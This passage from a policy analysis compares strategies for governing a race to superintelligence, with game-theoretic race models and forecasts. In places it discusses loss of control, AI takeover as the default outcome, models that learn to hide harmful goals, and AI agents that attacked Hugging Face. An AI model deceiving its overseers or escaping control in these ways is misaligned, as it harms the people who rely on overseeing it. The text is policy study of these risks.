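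| Offence and defence | Guards can protect the project (implied) | Rivals will not sabotage it (undefended) | Sabotage beats protection (stated) | AI attackers may overwhelm defences (implied) | Force can stop a cheat (stated) |

Three of the four undefended claims are about what a rival government would choose to do. We would learn little about those choices from better tests of AI models.

### Agreements behind opposite policies

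All five positions assume that superintelligence is possible soon and would be strategically decisive. MIRI shares this assumption even though it thinks nobody can win a race. MIRI's Barnett and Scher accept that if a superintelligence were "miraculously" aligned, the United States could use it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. They therefore share much of Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence could do, but disagree with him about whether anyone would control it.

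The positions agree less closely about dates because they refer to different levels of AI. The 2025 Statement, as quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Amodei's "powerful AI" only has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Someone could without contradiction want to build powerful AI quickly and ban superintelligence.

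Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both expect rivals to want to sabotage the leader. This is why Delaney advises supporters of an American race to threaten severe retaliation and to reassure China that the United States does not plan to crush it.

Hendrycks and MIRI both expect a full-speed race to end in loss of control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "highly likely and the default" in a full-throttle recursion, even with the best existing safeguards. Barnett and Scher of MIRI call it the default outcome if superintelligence is built in the near term.

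Their remedies differ, however. MIRI would wait for robust solutions to the technical problems. Hendrycks and colleagues think controlling a recursion is like steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, so it needs constant adjustment and has no final solution. If they are right, governments could not wait for alignment to be solved before ending a halt. They would have to judge whether some continuing system of controls was good enough.

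MAIM and the halt also both rely on force. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states will break treaties without a threat of force behind them, and MIRI's draft treaty allows its members to destroy a violator's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues include a "joint off-switch" among the measures that would make MAIM more stable. Barnett and Scher use almost the same name, Off Switch, for the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They observe that MAIM would resemble their plan if states added enough monitoring and reduced their AI infrastructure.

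Pacing and halting overlap similarly. In 2025 Barnett and Scher mainly asked governments to preserve the option to halt, which would not commit anyone to using it. In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked for tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. Someone could support both requests without having decided whether to slow down or for how long.

### Can sabotage stop a national project?

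The proposals for a national project and for MAIM are both motivated by the fear that a rival will build superintelligence. If sabotage reliably works, a national project will fail or provoke a war. If it doesn't, MAIM's threat of sabotage isn't credible.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a developer could not protect itself by building its data centre underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and putting it underground would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

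These are good reasons to think that sabotage would work at first. Barnett and Scher ask whether it would keep working, since the developer can fix the weakness each attack exposes, and the attacker might eventually run out of usable methods. That would be a problem for MAIM, which needs sabotage to work for as long as the standoff lasts, whereas a national project needs to survive only until it wins.

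The two camps can agree about the evidence and still draw different conclusions from it. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats weak security at American labs as an emergency, while a supporter of MAIM could conclude that it helps keep the peace.

A rival also has to be willing to attack. Delaney suggests that the United States could make China less afraid by writing into its AI's specifications that the AI must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build an AI without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits. For the promise to be credible, China would also have to verify the safeguard and believe that American developers could align a superintelligence well enough to make it obey.

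Proof that sabotage works would weaken the case for the national project more than proof that it fails would strengthen it, because even a project that sabotage can't stop may produce an AI that nobody can control.

### Can the entente solve alignment in time?

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* distinguishes an arms race from a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose if either reaches the finish. Proponents of the entente and of a halt disagree about which kind of race AI development is. The answer depends on whether developers can solve alignment in the time the coalition's lead gives them.

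Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over. They predict only that they will not lose control of it. He gives two reasons to doubt this prediction:

- Most alignment work trains a model not to *say* harmful things, which may leave it with harmful goals that it has learned to hide.
- The first AGI will probably combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such combinations is primitive.

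Both reasons date from 2024. Researchers have since studied agents that use tools much more closely, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that developers still could not reliably control them.

Further evidence could shift this dispute either way. If Amodei is right, developers should find it easier to detect and correct faults as their methods improve, including in models much more capable than those they practised on. Methods that work on one generation should keep failing on the next if MIRI is right. Repeated failures of this kind would be strong evidence against the entente, but repeated successes would be weaker evidence against the halt, because MIRI expects the decisive problems to appear only in AIs too powerful for people to recover from a mistake.

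One reply to Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* calls this last claim "deeply implausible", on the grounds that researchers can learn from models that are nearly superintelligent. Learning from such models would help the entente a great deal if the coalition stopped long enough to study them.

In a wide range of other cases, neither side's estimate is right. For example, if alignment takes five years, the entente's lead of one or two years is too short, but a halt need not last for decades.

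### Threats or inspections first?

MAIM's supporters and MIRI both want states to be able to inspect one another's AI projects. They disagree about whether governments would accept inspections before experiencing a standoff.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis, like Barnett and Scher, worries that the threat depends on states already having good information. Barnett and Scher add that getting this information may take substantial cooperation.

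Both views have some historical support. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences after each had become able to destroy the other, which fits the order Hendrycks expects. The naval powers that scrapped warships under the 1922 Washington treaty had not first gone through such a standoff. But warships and missile defences are much easier to see than the work inside a data centre, so neither precedent shows that governments could verify limits on AI.

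An OpenAI employee who replied to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* expects a halt to drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which the employee thinks would be terrible for safety. MAIM could have the same effect, because a state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its work. Under either policy, states would have to detect secret projects faster than the policy encouraged new ones.

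Barnett and Scher also object that MAIM doesn't solve misalignment. They argue that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to dominate each other, both might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. This objection is partly unfair to Hendrycks, whose scheme lets a state sabotage a rival's project because the rival might lose control of it. The objection holds if both governments underestimate that danger, since neither would then threaten sabotage to prevent it. But such governments wouldn't sign MIRI's treaty either.

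### How much time, and with which models?

Pacing and the halt differ most obviously in length. Amodei wants an extra year or two, while Barnett and Scher say a halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". A fixed end date makes little sense to them because, they say, the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence.

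Pacing would also let safety researchers study models as they improve, whereas a halt would limit them to roughly the models they already have. If those models are still too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, as Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were, even a long halt might produce little progress.

MIRI answers that the models researchers would learn most from may be too dangerous to build, and that a long halt would leave time for research that doesn't depend on them. Barnett and Scher mention AI designs with better safety properties, improvements to human intelligence, and whole brain emulation (reproducing a human brain in a computer). All of these are speculative, and a government asked to stop AI for decades would want evidence that at least one of them could work.

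The choice between pacing and a halt depends on how much safety research remains and how quickly it can progress with present models. A decade of research on weak models might achieve less than two years on stronger ones, or it might be the only safe way to proceed.

### Disputes about values

Two people could agree about all seven premises and still choose different policies because they rank the outcomes differently. Delaney thinks the case for MAIM also depends on how likely alignment is to be solved, how bad a nuclear war would be, and how valuable a future shared with China would be. The first is a question of fact, though a hard one. The other two are largely questions of value, although how many people a nuclear war would kill is a factual matter.

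Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that he does not know what the right values are, so he wants institutions that can correct their mistakes and let different values flourish. His fear of an authoritarian future therefore rests on more than a belief that American values are better. His argument is a strong objection to a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. It is also a reason to worry about permanent American dominance, unless American institutions would preserve that openness once they had no rivals, which is again a question of fact.

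Some disputes that look like disagreements about values may be disagreements about probabilities. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thinks the crucial question is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. Someone with beliefs like these could think extinction much worse than dictatorship and still favour a race, because dictatorship seemed several times more likely.

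Another partly factual dispute is how much people would lose by waiting for AGI. Tegmark believes that controllable tools can provide almost everything people now want from AI, so they would lose little by waiting another couple of decades. Amodei expects much more from general systems. Both want to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but they disagree about which kind of AI that would take.

Attitudes to risk are harder to reconcile. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay close to that limit with AI. They warn that officials might instead accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival, an attitude they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than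 Red". Hendrycks is therefore close to MIRI on risk, even though he rejects a moratorium.

The Statement's demand for strong public support is also about values, so a breakthrough in alignment would not settle disagreement over it. The demand would apply even after scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely. One person who replied to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* would accept the scientific condition but not the public one, because people have also opposed smallpox vaccination and seat-belt laws.

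All five positions share at least the value judgment that it would be bad for humanity to lose control of its future. *The Hopium Wars* describes a small school of thought that rejects this judgment. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, for example, has asked why the smartest should not become powerful. People who welcome being replaced by machines could accept MIRI's whole forecast and see no reason to halt AI development.

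### Barnett and Scher's ratings

Barnett and Scher compare the levels of four risks across four scenarios. "Light touch" means continued private development with little government intervention, and "threat of sabotage" is their version of MAIM. "Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
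|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt does at least as well as every other scenario in every column, so it comes first however a reader weights the four risks, for instance by caring more about war than about misuse. The threat of sabotage likewise does at least as well as a national project in every column. Weights do matter when comparing the threat of sabotage with a light touch, because a light touch has a lower risk of war but higher risks of misuse and loss of control.

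Changing the weights can't change which strategy ranks first, so the result depends on the individual ratings, which in turn depend on Barnett and Scher's premises. They rate the risks of a halt as low on the assumption that it happens and holds. They list as a drawback that a halt would be "difficult to implement", but don't include this in the ratings. They also acknowledge that readers may disagree with their assumptions about political and technical feasibility. An attempted halt that collapsed into a secret race could carry high risks of both war and loss of control.

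They treat the national project differently and list seven ways it could fail, from an insufficient lead to an authoritarian seizure of power. A fairer comparison would rate either both policies when they succeed or both attempts, including their likely failures. Comparing successes would remove much of the difference in the first column, because a successful national project would by definition have kept control of its AI. If we compare attempts, the halt may still come out ahead, but its risks would no longer all be low or moderate.

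The ratings for war depend on a similar assumption. The halt is rated "low" and the threat of sabotage "high", although both may involve attacks on data centres. The difference is reasonable if the major powers have agreed to inspections and know which activities would provoke an attack. It would shrink if one of them refused to join the halt or cheated.

The high misuse risk rating for a light touch assumes that defensive technology will often fail against attackers helped by AI. The low rating for a national project assumes that the project can keep its models out of terrorists' hands. Aschenbrenner would accept both assumptions, since he wants the project partly for its security.

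The ratings for lock-in also depend partly on values. Barnett and Scher rate the national project "high" partly because it might impose American values on the world. Someone who thought American leadership would protect freedom could accept their forecast and still give a lower rating. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that the halt's central control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian rule.

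A "high" rating for loss of control does not depend entirely on MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Barnett and Scher include the possibility that a rushed project fails even if alignment is easy. Aschenbrenner fears the same failure in a close race, and would lower the rating only if the leader had time to spare.

### One scenario or two?

Barnett and Scher base one scenario on both Aschenbrenner and Amodei, which makes sense for the premises they share. Both plans depend on the United States staying ahead, aligning its AI, avoiding a war and turning better models into military power, so most of the seven failures would ruin either plan.

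It works less well for the ratings. Amodei would keep American companies separate, so the entente would still have the corporate racing that Barnett and Scher list as a drawback of the light-touch scenario. It would also have to protect the secrets of several companies. But without a single command, a few officials may be less likely to seize power at home.

Barnett and Scher also cite Amodei's 2024 essay when they say that the project might impose American values globally. His bargain can involve considerable coercion, especially of China, but he has a milder aim than imposing one country's values on everyone. His later proposals for legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are also directly relevant to the danger of lock-in. Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025, before he made those proposals or called for pacing.

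They allow for some of this variety, saying that their analysis also covers softer forms of government involvement with different leadership or less emphasis on military dominance. It is therefore fair to treat Aschenbrenner and Amodei together when asking whether a lead can be won and used. But the risks of their proposals should be rated separately, with the entente treated as a mixture of the national project and the light touch.

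Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* combines even more positions by dividing the community into two camps, people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race. MAIM and pacing fit neither camp well, since both would restrain development without banning it. Tegmark also associates the racers with voluntary self-regulation, but Aschenbrenner wants a government project and Amodei now wants binding laws.

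One reply suggests a more useful division between people who try to make superintelligence safe because they think stopping the race is nearly impossible, and people who try to stop the race because they think building superintelligence safely during one is nearly impossible. The two groups could have exactly the same values and disagree only about which task is less hopeless.

### The strategies that Hendrycks rejects

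Hendrycks and colleagues make their own case for MAIM partly by rejecting three alternatives.

**The hands-off strategy** would put no restrictions on developers, chip sales or the release of models. None of the five positions proposes this. Supporters of the strategy claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a cure usually takes longer to develop than a new disease takes to spread, and that power and water systems often run old software that operators cannot quickly fix. Barnett and Scher reject a light-touch approach for similar reasons.

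The moratorium strategy would stop AI development immediately or when tests detected a dangerous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible because armed forces want such capabilities and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". This is a good objection to a voluntary pause, but it applies much less to the treaty MIRI later drafted, which includes inspections, chip tracking and the use of force.

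This objection is also hard to reconcile with the rest of *Superintelligence Strategy*. To support MAIM and keep chips away from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose tamper-evident cameras in data centres, chips that report their location, and AI inspectors that could check a project without revealing its secrets. If these measures work, they could also help verify a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the technology will take time to develop and that governments won't accept it until they feel threatened. In that case, they would be objecting only to a moratorium now, and a verified one might still be possible later.

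**The monopoly strategy** would concentrate advanced AI in one project. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind an American Manhattan Project in a desert compound that satellites could easily see. Many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would attack or escalate before it accepted such a project, which is also the reasoning behind MAIM. This objection assumes that sabotage is easy and that China would dare to use it. If China would not attack, the project would no longer be sure to provoke the response they predict, but the danger of losing control would remain.

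They give much less attention to an international version of the monopoly, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, because it has attracted less interest from policymakers. That does not show that it would be unsafe or unworkable. Barnett and Scher treat such a project as one possible way to resume development cautiously after a halt.

The three rejected strategies do not include the entente or pacing. The objection to monopoly applies to the entente to the extent that the coalition seeks military superiority over China, because China would have a similar motive to attack. It applies less to pacing, which would narrow the lead unless China slowed down too. So although both comparisons reject a national project and unrestricted development, they give little direct guidance on the policy Amodei proposed in 2026.

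## What changes if AI arrives later or faster

The five positions rest on assumptions about when superintelligence will come and how quickly AI will improve after AGI. If either assumption is wrong, some of their policies lose their purpose and others become easier to carry out. To find out which, we can change the date and the takeoff speed one at a time, keeping each position's other premises fixed.

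### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts range from 2028 to 2050, partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. At that point, an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

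In August the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier, and published a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which ends in about May 2028. If programmers are now only 1.04 times as fast, the low end of a METR study, the wait is about 44 months. If they are twice as fast but the gain doubles only every ten months, it is 42. Either change moves the date to 2030. Much of the evidence for the trend comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who Kokotajlo thinks probably overestimate the benefit.

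Two other groups, the public forecasting site Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), ask about more general abilities. FRI surveyed experts and people with a strong record of prediction, called superforecasters, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
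| Brendan Halstead of AI Futures, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", which must also do physical tasks such as assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
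| FRI experts, 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

FRI's median expert gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent, not 50. FRI has also said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

AI Futures assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is the right starting point for judging a policy to slow it down, because a forecast that allows for regulation would already include part of the policy's effect.

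### What ten more years would change

AI may arrive late because the technology is harder than expected or because people slow it down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his colleagues want to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. Both kinds of delay give researchers more time for alignment and verification, but they can have opposite effects on a halt.

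Suppose better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After ten years, the requirement would be about 59,000 times smaller. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would then need about 1.7 × 10²², not much more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow without approval. If the treaty's research ban held progress to 17 percent a year, the requirement would fall by a factor of less than 5 over the same decade. A halt that began now could therefore still be enforceable in ten years, but one that began ten years from now might not be. This is a good argument for acting early even if superintelligence is far off, though it is weaker if superintelligence is far off because algorithms have stopped improving so quickly.

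If AI arrives late, the main danger for the entente is that China will have learned to make enough advanced chips. Amodei thinks export controls can hold China back for a few years at most, but they may work for longer. China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, it plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* explains that each has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers to build them. The bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines within a decade, TrendForce (2026) reports. If UBS is right, the controls could still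 matter for AGI in the early 2030s, but it would be unsafe to rely on them in 2050.

If AI arrives later, a national project becomes safer but less necessary. Researchers could do more of the alignment work before the race, so the leader would need to use less of its lead for that work. But a crash programme that began now would give rivals decades to copy it or respond. Kannegieter adds that emergency measures such as nationalising labs and excluding foreign researchers could stifle the collaboration needed to solve the hard problems.

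AI arriving either early or late could weaken MAIM. *AI 2027* predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project thinks this has not happened, so Beijing may not yet be worried enough to threaten sabotage. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow a lot in the coming years, which would help MAIM.

Those years would also give developers time to protect their data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes two years, an underground site begun in late 2026 would open between 2032 and 2036, too late to protect a bid for superintelligence in 2028 but early enough for one in 2047.

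If dangerous models were decades away, the two pacing proposals would be affected differently. Amodei's slowdown would achieve little because the models available to study would be too weak, which is the reason he gives against a pause in 2023. The employees' request for tools to slow AI later would still make sense, and there would be more time to develop them.

### Do states race less if AGI seems far off?

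Governments' beliefs about when AI will arrive can affect whether they race. The RAND paper *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says the RAND paper combines two rival views of the race, as a prisoner’s dilemma and as a problem of trust.

In the model, two identical countries each choose baseline development or accelerated development, which is faster but neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first gains *W* more than the other. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, but one that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore gains a country

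*G* = (0.5 − *x*) × *W* − *c*.

If *G* is positive, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. If *G* is negative, mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country can't avoid the harm by holding back alone.

Dates enter when Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Let *I* be how much more a country earns per round under mutual restraint than by accelerating alone. If each country commits to one course until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

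*h* × *G* < (1 − *h*) × *I*.

If *G* = 6, *I* = 1 and each round lasts a year, restraint is stable when *h* is below one in seven, which means the countries expect to wait more than seven years for AGI. They would race if they believed Kokotajlo's date and hold back if they believed FRI's. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a low chance of AGI in each round makes cooperation easier, provided restraint brings greater benefits in the meantime.

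That condition may well fail, since faster development can also bring in more revenue before AGI. If *I* is −1 and *G* is still 6, restraint is never stable. If the danger outweighs the prize, so that *G* is instead −4, restraint is stable only when *h* is above one in five, which means an expected wait of less than five years. A government that feared AGI as much as MIRI does might hold back when AGI was close but pursue profits while it seemed distant.

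Threats can help sustain restraint when AGI is far off. Suppose each of two countries would respond to any acceleration by the other by accelerating permanently. Both can then keep holding back if AGI is sufficiently unlikely in each round and both do better by holding back together than by accelerating together. But each must be able to detect the other's acceleration, so verification is still needed even if AGI is expected to arrive late.

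Abraham and colleagues keep *h* fixed but acknowledge that it may change in practice. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes how it might jump. States may hold back for as long as they think no amount of money would get them to AGI quickly. Once they believe enough money would, each may fear that others have reached the same conclusion, and all may start to sprint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a related problem in another model, where verification slows the race during development but adds instability near breakout. Years of restraint would therefore be weak evidence that an agreement could survive once AGI is within reach.

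### The takeoff speed that MAIM needs

Delaney notes that a takeoff can be too fast for China to notice in time or too slow for the United States to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a takeoff lasts *T* months and covers *Y* years of progress at the old pace. If it lasts at least as long as the leader's lead of *L* months, the gap in technology grows to

*Y* × *L* / *T* years.

If a gap of *K* years is decisive, and the rival needs *n* months to notice the takeoff, decide what to do and sabotage it, MAIM works as intended only when

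*n* < *T* ≤ *Y* × *L* / *K*.

For example, if a takeoff covers 20 years of progress and a five-year gap is decisive, a six-month lead becomes decisive when the takeoff lasts less than 24 months. A rival that needs four months to act then has both a reason and enough time to stop any takeoff that lasts between 4 and 24 months. If the rival can steal models and cut the lead to one month, the lead is decisive only in takeoffs shorter than four months, which are too fast for the rival to stop.

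If takeoff is too fast, sabotage comes too late to prevent domination or loss of control. If takeoff is slow enough for the rival to keep up, the rival has less need of sabotage to avoid domination, but it may still want to sabotage the leader's project if it fears the leader will lose control of its AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years, which overlaps with this window. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time needed to train a new AI before its developers can benefit from better algorithms, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. The model leaves out AI speeding up chip design and production, which would shorten long takeoffs, so the forecasters then adjusted their forecasts for it. Together, the two changes make very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely in the forecasts, which helps MAIM a little.

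### How speed affects the other positions

The national project has no lower limit on *T*, because it doesn't need its rival to react. A faster takeoff also reduces the lead the project must keep for dominance, which is *K* × *T* / *Y* months. With the same illustrative numbers, a 24-month takeoff requires the whole six-month lead, while a six-month takeoff requires only a month and a half, which in principle leaves four and a half months for safety.

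But the project may be unable to use that time well. A six-month takeoff compresses a year's progress into about nine days, compared with more than a month in the slower case. Officials would have to recognise a dangerous model and stop before the next one replaced it. Automated researchers might speed up alignment work as much as everything else, in which case a fast takeoff would do less harm. But if alignment work depends on human judgement or on experiments that take a fixed time, a fast takeoff would leave too little time for it. A fast takeoff thus strengthens Aschenbrenner's claim that America must win but weakens his claim that it can win safely.

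The table shows the effect on each position when its other premises stay the same.

| Position | AGI near 2050 | Takeoff within months | Takeoff over many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Fails as a crash programme today | More reason to win, less hope of keeping control | Weakens, because a short lead is not decisive |
| Entente | Weakens as China makes its own chips | Weakens, because winning over other countries takes time | Mixed: more time to recruit members, but less military advantage |
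| MAIM | Weakens as developers protect their data centres | Fails if rivals cannot react in time | Weakens unless rivals fear loss of control |
| Pacing | Slowing now fails, but preparing to slow survives | Strengthens if the rules already exist | Weakens, because ordinary testing may keep up |
| Halt | Weakens as an immediate ban on training | More necessary but harder to enforce | Weakens, because developers can learn from failures |

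A fast takeoff gives developers few chances to learn from their mistakes, which supports MIRI's argument for a halt. It also shortens a breakout, so inspectors have less time to catch cheating. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should therefore want training limits well below the dangerous level, as in MIRI's draft. Higher limits would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits, and someone who expects a slow takeoff could accept them.

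### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the forecast that the five positions share. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because better AI methods have to be turned into useful products, which people and organisations then have to adopt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. Hospitals and other users whose mistakes can kill people have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power, and they expect people to keep control of AI through measures such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes.

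They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm that nobody can fully predict. They favour stronger cyber defences, AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict who can build powerful AI, because it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few hands, where a single failure could do more damage. These objections apply to a secret national project, chip controls and MIRI's treaty.

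Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. An automated coder could speed up AI research before any hospital bought it. It is unclear whether this is already happening on a large scale, since METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, while Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even rapid AI research would have to wait for slow tests in the real world. They could also point out that better security might have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though those agents did their damage without wide adoption.

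Resilience is useful whichever forecast is right. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a military version, intended to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. But stronger defences might not be enough against a superintelligence that nobody controls. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about that possibility, their policy also needs something like a halt or pacing.

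Parts of all five positions could still make sense even if AI arrived on FRI's late dates. MAIM's talks about red lines and its inspections would still be worth preparing, as would Amodei's limits on domestic surveillance. Aschenbrenner's advice to protect models from theft doesn't depend on a date. Whether a pause makes sense on long timelines, as Elmore claims, depends on what it forbids. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition would do little harm while nobody could build a superintelligence, whereas MIRI's training limits would restrict useful AI from the first day, perhaps for decades before the danger arrived.

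## A worked model of when a state should race or pause

Many people who think nobody can stop a race to superintelligence describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. Those who think an agreement is possible often describe it as a trust game, or stag hunt, like the one in Katzke and Futerman's paper. The model by Abraham and colleagues can produce either game.

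A blog post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a simple rule for when one game turns into the other. Suppose a state that builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability *r*, and that this would be *D* times as bad as winning is good. If neither state builds, nothing changes. Building alone is then worse than a mutual pause when

*r* > 1 / (1 + *D*).

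If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good (*D* = 9), the risk has to exceed 10 percent. The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. But *D* is a personal judgement. One commenter replies that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between death and living almost forever, which would lower *D*. If *D* is 1, the risk has to exceed 50 percent.

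The rule shows when a mutual pause is stable. It does not cover what a state should do if its rival races, or how much a lead matters.

### Capability against caution

Models of these questions go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

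If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or zero if this is negative. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk and five teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

Information can also make the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Inspectors could still check whether a state keeps its word, but Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests they should avoid revealing how close that state is to winning.

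Under full enmity, these teams consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. Few governments would view human extinction that way. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model in which a disaster can be much worse than losing the race.

### Four possible outcomes

Their model has two states, a leader and a rival, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. The winner's superintelligence is safe if the winner paused, but carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it raced. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both states. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

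The leader's chance of winning depends on the capability gap *Δ* and on technological uncertainty *σ*. If both states make the same choice, it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)).

With no gap, each state has an even chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/*σ*), which is about 4.5 if *σ* is 0.1 but only 2.1 if *σ* is 0.2. Racing therefore helps a state less when the uncertainty, *σ*, is greater.

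If a state's own safety level is *s* and its rival's is *s*′, where pausing counts as 1 and racing as 0.85, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′ × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′) × *C*].

Each state has two thresholds for *C*. It pauses if the other state does when *C* is above the lower threshold, and even if the other races when *C* is above the higher one. For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Raising *σ* to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, while lowering *W* to 0.7 with *σ* still at 0.1 gives 0.8 and 5.9. One line of the published derivation appears to contain a misprint, but the final thresholds follow correctly from the payoff formula.

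Comparing the two states' thresholds produces four possible worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** the only stable outcome is for both to pause.
- **Preemption:** the only stable outcome is for both to race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma but is broader.
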